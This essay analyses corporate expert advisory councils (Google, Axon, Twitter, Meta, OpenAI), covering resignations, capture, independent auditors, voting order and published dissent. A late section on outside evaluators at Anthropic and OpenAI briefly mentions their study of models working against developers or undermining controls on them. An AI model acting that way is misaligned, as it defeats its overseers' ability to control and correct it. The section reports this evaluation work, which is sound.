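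A dissenter who stays on the council can keep objecting, but the company can also keep displaying the dissenter's name. Whether staying or resigning does more good depends on how often the company gives way. Someone who wins one argument in five may reasonably stay, especially since a member can resign only once.

### Google's external council, 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members were to serve through 2019 and meet four times, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

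One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees started a petition to remove her because of her positions on immigration and on gay and transgender people. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reports nearly 2,500 signatures, and James gives a slightly higher number.

Two other members responded in the two ways Hirschman described. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat within days, as AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reports. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi stayed on, but he called the decision to ask for James's advice "a grave error" and hoped she would resign, according to a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019).

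Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met. The company said the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment". It named no successor and said only that it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The dispute was about how broad a council should be. According to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, the employees argued that AI harms some people more than others and that people from vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) replied that she took the invitation as a sign that Google wanted a wide range of views, and that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views.

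Joanna Bryson, another member, had asked Google how it chose the council. She writes in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) that the company wanted people who knew things it didn't, who differed widely from one another and who would criticise it forcefully but also listen. If that account is right, Google tried to recruit critics.

But a politically broad council can still be unbalanced on the question it has to answer. Google's council was going to spend a whole day testing the company's draft policy on facial recognition. A balanced panel for that task would have included people who wanted the technology banned and people who wanted few limits on it. James's published biography covered government and public policy, and doesn't show which view she would have added. Her opponents could argue that her other positions still mattered, because facial recognition might do most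 harm to the groups those positions concerned. Her defenders could answer that a company whose products nearly everyone uses should hear from conservatives.

Google's announcement had not included a procedure for removing a member. By closing the council, Google avoided having to overrule its staff or expel James, but the other members also lost their seats. Bryson thought people would be less safe as a result, because nobody outside the company had tested the policy. That claim is hard to judge because the council never met. Another company might conclude that it should appoint only uncontroversial people, which would probably exclude many experts who object to a product.

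### Axon's ethics board, 2022

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The Policing Project at New York University's law school staffed the board, and the project's founder, Barry Friedman, chaired it.

For about four years, speaking up had worked fairly well for members of Axon's AI ethics board. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they credited themselves with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

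In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a trial would need. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live surveillance cameras.

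Friedman had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without the consultation that the board's operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Nine of the 12 members published their resignation on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time the company had bypassed them and rushed ahead.

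Judging by the vote count, the dispute was about more than the original trial. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so if the same 12 people were still on the board, at least one of the nine who left had supported it. If all eight opponents resigned, the three members who stayed had all voted in favour, and the resignations turned an 8–4 majority against the trial into a 3–0 majority for it.

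MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith denied exploiting the shooting and said the public needed to discuss the idea. In The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*, he called the resignations "unfortunate" because the company hadn't heard the members' questions directly. That claim is hard to reconcile with Friedman's account. He acknowledged that Axon had moved quickly.

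Smith paused the project three days after announcing it and a day before the nine published their statement, but he may already have known that they were leaving. The plan had also alarmed people outside the company, so it isn't clear how much the resignations contributed. Axon didn't give up the idea. In April 2023 it still described armed robots as a long-term possibility, and that July it bought a Belgian drone maker. It told The Markup that it had no such product for sale.

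The former members kept speaking up after they left, publishing a report in January 2023 that called for safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision behind every use of force. But they could no longer see products before Axon announced them.

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The table compares the two bodies, using The Markup's reporting and Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

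| | AI Ethics Board | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | An outside chair, with staff from the Policing Project | An Axon executive vice president |
| Members | Academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials | Community leaders, restorative-justice advocates and academics from the US and UK |
| What it saw | New technologies, including the drone plan for more than a year | A limited number of early-stage products each year |
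| Power | Advisory | Advisory |
| Operating principles | Published, with a duty to consult the board | None on Axon's site in September 2023 |
| Reports | Published by the board | None on Axon's site in September 2023; Axon later offered one for 2023 |

Axon calls the new council independent. Its members may know more than the old board did about how policing affects neighbourhoods, and the old board had pressed Axon to listen to communities. But a company that shows its council only some products can leave out the ones most likely to make members revolt. Axon didn't directly answer when The Markup asked whether the council was advising on the drones.

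The Markup also found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports and recommendations from its website. The Policing Project, which had staffed the board, still describes several of the reports on its own site, in *Axon AI ethics Board*.

### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, 2022

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to advise on problems including hate speech, child exploitation and suicide. By 2022 it consisted of about 100 independent organisations, represented by volunteers. *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022) explains that the council had no power to make decisions and didn't review individual posts.

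Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. Sixteen former members wrote in CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022) that the new management never consulted the full council and repeatedly rescheduled its meetings.

On 8 December three members resigned: Eirliani Abdul Rahman, Anne Collier and Lesley Podesta. In their statement, *Members of Twitter's Trust & Safety Council Resign in Protest*, Collier said she could no longer find a reason to remain "in tacit support" of what Twitter had become. Abdul Rahman had written down in advance what would make her resign, and one of her conditions was the return of accounts that Twitter had banned for inciting violence. A member who sets conditions in advance is less likely to accept a series of small changes, each only slightly worse than the last.

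The three were careful not to condemn colleagues who stayed, some of whom hoped to go on protecting users or thought that "reason will prevail". Hirschman's theory allows that those who stay may still have influence, but the council closed four days after the resignations.

Musk amplified criticism of the three and accused them on Twitter of refusing for years to act on child exploitation. The council had only advised Twitter, and one of its groups worked on preventing child exploitation. The former members said the accusations led to a huge amount of abuse. On Monday 12 December, some of the remaining members asked the company to stop misrepresenting their role. That evening, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting, Twitter closed the council by email.

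Twitter said in the email that the council was "not the best structure" for bringing outside views into the company's work. It mentioned "bilateral or small group meetings" as an alternative, according to the text published by The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. Musk had earlier promised a new content moderation council but changed his mind. Twitter also took down the webpage describing the old council, Rappler reports.

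A company may learn as much from small meetings with experts as from a council. But meetings let it choose a different expert for each question without telling any of them what the others advised. Because these experts aren't members of a body, there are also no resignations for outsiders to notice.

The timing suggests that the resignations and the complaint hastened the closure, though Musk might have closed the council anyway, since he had inherited it. Fear of similar abuse may also explain why some people leave other councils without comment. Several Twitter members spoke to reporters only anonymously because they feared retaliation, and a psychologist with a practice might well prefer to leave quietly.

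### Lotte Rubæk and Meta, 2024

Lotte Rubæk leads a team in Denmark's Capital Region that treats children and adolescents who injure themselves. Rubæk spent three and a half years on Meta's global panel of experts on self-harm, according to the podcast The Psychology of Self-Injury, before resigning publicly in 2024.

Rubæk resigned in frustration after trying for years, with little success, to get Meta to remove Instagram posts that could prompt vulnerable people to harm themselves. When she resigned, she told Meta that she no longer believed the panel had "a real positive impact" on young people's safety, according to The Daily Beast's *Meta Adviser on Suicide and Self-Harm Quits in Frustration*, which cites her interview with the Observer. Meta replied that it was making "significant progress" and had recently announced that it would hide content about suicide and self-harm from all teenagers.

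Both accounts could be partly right. Meta credits its consultations with a stricter rule on graphic images of cutting, so the experts may have influenced the written policy. Rubæk's complaint was about the posts that stayed up, and an adviser can persuade a company to change a rule without seeing much change in what patients find on their phones.

Rubæk was the only member to resign, and the panel continued. Meta still says it regularly consults experts from more than 20 countries. But Rubæk was no longer in the suicide and self-harm group when Meta recruited from it for the AI council in 2026. Meta might never have offered Rubæk a seat, and Rubæk might have refused one. Still, a resignation over one product can affect advice on another two years later in this way, without the company removing anybody.

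Rubæk seems to have remained a public critic. In August 2026 a psychologist accused Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former Danish prime minister who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, of playing down Meta's harm to children (Jæger (2026), in *Psykolog langer ud efter Helle Thorning-Schmidt*). The Danish newspaper B.T. spelled the psychologist's name "Lotte Rudbæk".

### The two names missing from OpenAI's list

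In October 2025, Digital Watch listed Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski among the eight founding members, but their names are not on a copy of OpenAI's page stored on 16 June 2026.

The page is still dated 14 October 2025 and has no note of a change. The thanks to "this initial group" also remain, so a new reader would conclude that the council started with six people.

No explanation from OpenAI, Johansen or Przybylski has come to light. Johansen's job at OpenAI would be an ordinary reason to leave a council of outside experts, but the company hasn't confirmed that it was the reason. There is no similar clue about Przybylski. Nothing published connects either absence with a disagreement, and the list doesn't establish that both people left, because a web editor could have made a mistake.

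Two departures in eight months wouldn't be remarkable in any case. If each of eight members has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, because of workload or a new job, the chance that at least two leave within eight months is about 31%. If the yearly chance is one in ten, it is about 10%.

### Telling turnover from removal

To interpret a change like this, an outsider first needs to know the members' terms of office. Google had announced that its council would serve through 2019, so outsiders could tell that the closure in April came about nine months early. Published terms also showed that the US health secretary had dismissed the vaccine committee's members before their terms ended. OpenAI's page gives no dates that would allow the same check.

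Fixed terms don't fully protect critics, because a company can wait for a critic's term to end and then not renew it. Readers would also need to know how often the company renews members, and whether those it drops had objected more than those it keeps.

The rules should also state the grounds for removal and who decides whether they apply. Missing several meetings, leaking plans or hiding a financial tie would be reasonable grounds. "Loss of confidence" would not, because it would let a company remove someone for disagreeing. Clear grounds would also protect the company. If Google had published its grounds, it could have told its staff whether they covered a member's outside opinions.

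Announcing departures is the easiest of these measures. In February 2019 Facebook added one expert to its published list of those it had consulted on suicide and self-harm, and its *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (2019) gives the date and time of the change. Google left its original announcement online, with the eight names, and put a dated note of the closure at the top. OpenAI could likewise report each departure in one sentence, giving the person's name, the date, and whether they resigned, finished a term or took another job.

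Even a full notice would give only the company's version, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the member from giving their own. OpenAI's page mentions no such agreement. Google encouraged its members to share "generalizable learnings", which implies they would have kept some specifics private. Axon's board members revealed their vote and the limits of the proposed trial when they resigned, so either their terms allowed it or Axon chose not to enforce them.

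OpenAI's past terms for its own employees are better known. Until May 2024 it asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. The episode shows why a council member's silence after leaving is poor evidence that they left content, though it doesn't show what council members have signed.

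A company has good reason to protect unreleased products, and an agreement can do that without forbidding criticism. It could let departing members say whether they left over a disagreement and, in general terms, what it was about. Such an agreement would have allowed Rubæk's stated reasons for leaving Meta, since they concerned posts that anyone on Instagram could find.

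## Capture and the arrangements meant to prevent it

A council can become less willing to object even if it keeps all its members. Capture is a lasting state in which a body meant to check a company serves that company's interests. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying government regulators, so it needs some adjustment to fit expert councils.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to each company but costs each customer only a little, so companies lobby hard for it and customers barely notice it. One of his examples was the US board that licensed airlines, which hadn't let any new company onto the main routes since its creation in 1938.

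A decision that an industry likes is not enough to prove capture under the test Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. A regulator that helps an industry by mistake, or because the industry was right, does not count as captured.

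Nobody outside OpenAI could run the test on its wellbeing council, because the second step needs a record of the council's advice. Capture also depends on the council's purpose, since members of a council set up to improve a company's designs aren't captured when they improve them. The charge of capture makes sense once the company presents the council to the public as a safeguard, as Facebook did with its Messenger Kids advisers.

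### Capture through a shared outlook

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak set out to explain how US financial regulators could come to see the world as bankers did without being bribed. People tend to adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, those with higher status and those they know socially, and regulators had all three reasons to listen to bankers.

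Council members might have them too. A psychologist who designs digital treatments may feel at home among product teams, AI researchers currently have a lot of prestige, and members get to know staff through regular meetings. This kind of capture would meet Carpenter and Moss's test only if the company had cultivated the members on purpose, but the advice would suffer either way.

Capture is hard to identify because members also learn things from the company. A psychologist who drops an objection after seeing good trial data has changed their mind for a good reason, but to an outsider this looks the same as capture. One clue is whether members also soften on subjects where the company has given them no new evidence.

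A selection effect is present from a panel's first reviews, while capture develops later. Suppose one panel objects to two of the first ten features it reviews and to two of ten in its third year, while another objects to five of the first ten and then also to two. The panels look identical in the third year, but only the second could have been captured, because the first objected just as rarely at the start. The second panel's objections might also have fallen because the features improved or because the company replaced the members who objected. To check, the company could show the original members an early proposal they objected to. If they now accept it and the evidence hasn't changed, neither better features nor new members can explain the shift.

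The remedies can conflict. Short terms give members less time to absorb the company's outlook, but each renewal decision gives the company another chance to drop a critic. A single non-renewable term avoids most of both problems, but the council loses experienced members.

### Meta's Oversight Board

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, lists the choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. The board can sit inside the company or outside it. Each choice affects a different weakness, so a board with very independent funding can still be powerless.

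Meta put its Oversight Board outside the company and funded it through a trust. The company committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it can't take the money back. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for deciding a case against Meta.

Meta picked the board's four co-chairs, who then chose the other first members jointly with the company. Meta also appointed the trustees. The board announced its first 20 members in May 2020. Since then, it has found its own new members, whom the trustees formally appoint. The effect of Meta's early choices could outlast its involvement, because people tend to recruit colleagues whose judgement they already respect.

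The trust also offers less security than it seems to. Facebook expected the first $130 million to last about six years. To continue after that, the board needs more money from Meta, which gives members a reason not to become intolerable to the company.

The members haven't behaved as though this worried them much. In 2021 they overturned Meta's decision in 14 of 20 cases. That figure is weak evidence of independence, since they had picked hard cases from more than a million appeals, and restoring a post does Meta almost no harm. Their recommendations about larger matters are a better test. In 2023 the board recommended that Meta suspend the accounts of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, for at least six months for threatening opponents with violence in a video. Meta took down the video, as the board's decision required, but refused to suspend him and published its reasons.

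When Facebook asked the board to review the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it didn't mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Journalists later revealed how large the programme was, and the board said publicly that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming. The board criticised Meta again in April 2025, this time for announcing major changes to its hateful speech rules hastily and outside its regular procedure. Members who rebuke the company like this don't seem captured, but Meta can still avoid their advice by not asking for it.

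### Johnson & Johnson's compassionate-use committee

In 2015 Johnson & Johnson asked New York University's medical school to choose a committee to advise it on requests from seriously ill patients for medicines still in trials. A company may not have enough of such a medicine for everyone who asks. The committee included doctors, ethicists and patient representatives, and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan chaired it.

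Johnson & Johnson paid the medical school to run the committee. The company's doctors screened the requests first, and the committee then considered cases without knowing who the patients were. The company kept the final decision, and it extended the model to other drugs. Caplan and his colleagues, who ran the committee, described its ethical framework in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2018. Nobody knows how a committee picked by the company would have ruled on the same requests.

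Under the arrangement, Johnson & Johnson chose the university but did not invite the members itself. The members always answered the same question, which was whether a particular patient should get the drug. An AI company asking whether to launch a chatbot for teenagers usually wants a particular answer. Johnson & Johnson had less reason to look for a friendly university, because it gained little from any particular answer and quite a lot from not having to refuse dying patients by itself.

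### The auditor in Meta's settlement

On 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial over harm to children, Meta settled with 51 state and territorial attorneys general for up to about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Her approval means a court can now enforce its terms.

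One of these requires an independent auditor for Instagram and Facebook. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the terms in detail:

- **Appointment:** Meta and a committee of attorneys general choose the auditor together, within 60 days.
- **Payment:** Meta pays the auditor's reasonable costs and can challenge them as excessive.
- **Access:** the auditor can see staff, systems, raw data and internal messages, except for legally privileged material, and Meta has to describe anything it withholds.
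- **Reports:** Meta comments on a draft before the auditor finishes each annual report.
- **Length:** the auditor stays for five reports.

The auditor can also take concerns directly to the states, as the California Attorney General's Office emphasised. No council member at OpenAI or Meta is known to have a comparable right.

Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, describe the auditor's recommendations as mostly non-binding. But if the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it and get the auditor's approval.

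Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't see the data. But the auditor must publish a summary of each report, including any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them. Neither company publishes that much about its expert council's advice. The summaries will be less useful if Meta can call much of the material confidential.

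The settlement also sets some standards in advance, which OpenAI could have done for adult mode. Within a year, any age checks Meta uses from other companies must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. For Meta's own checks, the limits are 7% and 14% in the first year, then 5% and 10%. OpenAI's system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. These limits give an auditor who has grown fond of Meta's staff less room to be lenient, because anyone with the test results can see whether Meta met them.

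Other terms leave more to judgement. Meta must stop teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and the states will send it examples of what counts. It must also stop misleading the public about how well its safety features work, but the audit doesn't cover this promise, and the states can enforce it only if most of the six offices on their committee agree. The auditor therefore won't check whether press releases, where companies usually mention their experts, exaggerate new features.

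Requiring both sides to approve the auditor rules out a known friend of Meta, and probably a known critic too. The auditor they agree on may well be a large professional firm that hopes to work for other technology companies later, which gives it some reason to appear reasonable to Meta. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that whistleblowers consider the auditor a key part of the settlement but that nobody thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico, which took Meta to court separately, didn't get an equivalent provision.

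The auditor has no track record yet. If the first reporting period lasts a year from the auditor's start, the first public summary will appear around the beginning of 2028. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants someone independent to measure the harm young people experience, as well as whether Meta has kept its promises. An audit could confirm that Meta enforces a two-hour time limit, for example, and still miss harm to teenagers during those two hours.

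According to Bracy's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*, Meta said the settlement would also create an independent foundation for social media research, and that it would share data from consenting users with the foundation. But PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed agreement or the judgment. The foundation appears to be Meta's own promise, which the states couldn't enforce through the settlement. Researchers who rely on it for data would also need to know who appoints its directors, because Stigler's worry about capture applies to the foundation as much as to a regulator.

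### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, have worked inside Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They study dangers such as a model working against its developers, not the wellbeing of teenagers, but the arrangement is relevant to wellbeing councils because their members generally know only what the company chooses to present.

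Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

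METR's reports from the autumn show how giving evaluators more access can come with more redaction of what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal Anthropic report, under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether, but Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is believable, but a company could also give it to withhold embarrassing evidence.

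METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know it exists and roughly how much the conclusions depend on it. When OpenAI writes that expert feedback shaped a feature, readers don't know whether any evidence was withheld or how much the claim depends on it.

The evaluators also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Captured evaluators would have had little reason to publish that. But capture takes time, and these evaluators had only just arrived.

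The writer SE Gyges had predicted that the arrangement wouldn't work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. METR's ties are close to what Kwak described, and disclosing them doesn't remove them. The usual defence is that few people can do this work and most of them know each other. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic weakens the prediction that it would go easy on the company, but doesn't answer Gyges's other complaint, that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given METR.

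OpenAI's assessors have narrower and shorter assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the organisations OpenAI picked but agreed that the company had fallen short of the pledge.

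A six-week visit leaves little time to make friends. But an organisation that hopes to be invited to the next phase has a reason to be agreeable during the first, as a council member does when their term is about to end.

Apollo Research insisted on being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A psychologist invited onto a wellbeing council could ask for the same right. The psychologist could then say, without revealing anything about the product, that the company had shown members the wording of an alert, for instance, but not how often the alert failed.

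Six companies have also promised the US government to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, notes that the accord behind these promises is nonbinding.

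If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditors will be in much the same position as the commercial ethics boards that GAO tested with its fictitious gel, because a strict auditor might lose clients. The settlement with the states avoids part of this problem because Meta can't switch to a friendlier auditor on its own.

### Voting at the same time

Some protections apply to the meeting itself. Members of the FDA's drug committees used to vote one after another, and the FDA worried that early votes were influencing later ones. In 2007 it began moving its committees to simultaneous voting. The FDA now reads out each person's vote afterward, and members explain their reasons.

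A simple model shows how much the order could matter. Suppose each of eight experts has a 70% chance of judging a drug correctly. They vote in turn, and each follows their own judgement unless one side is already ahead by two votes, in which case they join it. Whenever the first two agree, everyone else follows, so the chance of a unanimous vote is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

When the eight experts vote in turn, all of them are wrong 9% of the time. When they vote at the same time, they are unanimous only about 6% of the time and almost never unanimously wrong. Leaving aside ties, the majority is wrong about 15% of the time when they vote in turn and 6% when they vote at the same time.

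Real experts don't follow such a mechanical rule, and they also agree because they have read the same data. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord tried to separate imitation from this kind of agreement, using votes that FDA committee members had cast in sequence. They concluded that some members did follow earlier voters against their own judgement. Their estimates depend on a statistical model of what each member would have thought alone, which nobody can observe. In *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), Philippe Urfalino and Pascaline Costa compared votes from before and after the FDA switched to simultaneous voting and found that unanimity became less common. One would expect this if members had been following each other, though drugs that were harder to evaluate or more divisive questions could also have caused it.

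Herding affects how to read the earlier research on conflicts of interest. Lurie and colleagues found that removing every member with a conflict wouldn't have changed the outcome of any meeting, but the meetings they studied took place before the reform. Their calculation removes a conflicted member's own vote but not the votes it influenced. If a respected consultant to a drug company voted first and three others followed the consultant's lead, the calculation would remove only the consultant's vote.

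The discussion before a simultaneous vote can still influence how members vote. A company could address this by collecting written answers before the members meet and again afterwards, which would also show who changed their mind. For OpenAI's council, this would have shown whether all eight members opposed adult mode or whether some supported it but didn't say so.

These arrangements don't help if the members already agreed with the company when they joined. For example, eight people who favoured a feature beforehand will support it whatever order they vote in.

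### Publishing dissent

The European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines must try to reach a consensus on whether to recommend a drug. If it can't, EU law requires its opinion to include the majority's position and the dissenting ones, with their grounds. The agency publishes the dissents with its assessment. National governments appoint most of the members, so a drug company can't remove a member who dissented.

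A member of a company's council has no such protection, and some might keep quiet to avoid losing their seat or attracting the kind of abuse Twitter's advisers suffered. The company could publish the dissenters' reasons without their names. Readers would then at least know the argument, though they couldn't check whether a dissenter had ties to a competitor or whether the same person objected every time.

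Publishing dissent can also help a company that has a good product, because a few public objections can do less harm than readers' suspicion that the company is hiding some. In the earlier example with eight separate judges, each of whom endorses 80% of good features and 20% of bad ones, a single endorsement picked by the company raises the chance that a feature is good from 50% to only 55%. If the company instead publishes a vote of five to three in favour, each endorsement multiplies the odds by four and each objection divides them by four. The odds become 4⁵/4³, or 16 to one, which is a 94% chance that the feature is good.

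The figure falls if the members influence each other or if the company picked them for their opinions. Even then, readers who know how the members split can try to correct for these effects.

### A duty to answer

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal. The public can read the reply. Meta has a similar duty to answer its Oversight Board.

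A duty to answer advice publicly leaves the decision with the company but makes ignoring the advice more awkward, because the company has to write down a reason that journalists, regulators and lawyers can later compare with what happened. In January 2026, OpenAI told its council that it meant to go ahead with adult mode despite objections. If it had owed the members a public answer, it would have had to explain before launch why it thought its age checks were good enough.

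A company can satisfy the duty with a polite paragraph that commits it to nothing. It can also accept many small recommendations, reject the one that would cost money, and report a high rate of acceptance. A more useful rule would require the company to say what evidence would change its decision. Meta would then have had to say what evidence of harm would be enough to change its decision on the surgery filters.

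Requiring a company to answer its council's advice can also make the council bolder or more timid. Members may take more care over advice that will become public, but a company that doesn't want to reject advice in writing has a reason to appoint people whose advice it can accept.

### Which arrangement acts where

The table compares these arrangements at the six points where selection happens: who the company considers, who it invites, who accepts, what it asks, who stays and what it publishes.

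| Arrangement | Point it acts on | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body appoints members | Who is considered and invited | Choose the outside body |
| Reserved seats or selection by lot | Who is invited | Define who qualifies |
| Company and regulators choose jointly | Who is invited | Refuse known critics |
| A trust pays the members | Who stays | Decline to add money |
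| Fixed terms with announced departures | Who stays | Choose the successors |
| Wide access to data and staff | What the panel is asked | Withhold what it calls privileged or secret |
| Simultaneous voting | None; it limits herding | Choose members who already agree |
| Published dissent | What is published, and perhaps who accepts | Avoid asking the question |
| A right to describe limits on access | What is published, and perhaps who accepts | Redact the evidence itself |
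| A duty to answer advice | What is published | Give an empty answer |

Few of these arrangements directly affect who accepts an invitation to join. A critic is more likely to join a council that will publish dissent, but the company can do little to recruit someone who wants nothing to do with its product. A company could also adopt any one row of the table and leave the others unchanged. If it let a university choose the members but asked them only about the colour of a warning, the university's independence would make little difference.

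The arrangements also cause delays. Meta and the states had 60 days to choose an auditor and then up to 90 more to agree on a work plan, so five months could pass before the audit itself started. A company with a standing panel would go through this setup only once, but it would still have to wait for advice on each new feature. The wait matters most when the feature is meant to protect people. If an alert to parents would prevent some suicides, delaying it for a two-month review would allow some of them to happen.

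Giving more people access to a company's plans raises the risk of a leak. If each of eight members has a 1% chance of leaking a plan, the chance that at least one does is about 8%, and with 20 people it is 18%. Formal ways to dissent may reduce the temptation to leak, since a member who can publish an objection has less reason to go to a journalist. OpenAI's members had no formal way to publish objections, and newspapers reported their objection to adult mode.

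Strict rules will also put off some good candidates. A specialist may accept a ban on owning shares but not one on working for any AI company for two years after leaving the panel. Others may be willing to advise in private but not to have their votes made public. If those who drop out are mostly the cautious and the busy, the panel may end up with a larger share of campaigners and enthusiasts than the field has.

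The company may also tell the panel less. Staff who expect their doubts to appear in a public report have a reason to leave them out of the presentation, and lawyers will advise them to. Anthropic dealt with this by giving METR the evidence and then redacting much of it, while Facebook didn't mention cross-check to its board. A company could hold confidential discussions while a feature is still in early design, and apply the rules on voting, dissent and public answers only when it decides whether to launch. Engineers could then admit early on that something didn't work, but by the formal vote, panel members might have spent months helping to build the feature and find it hard to oppose.
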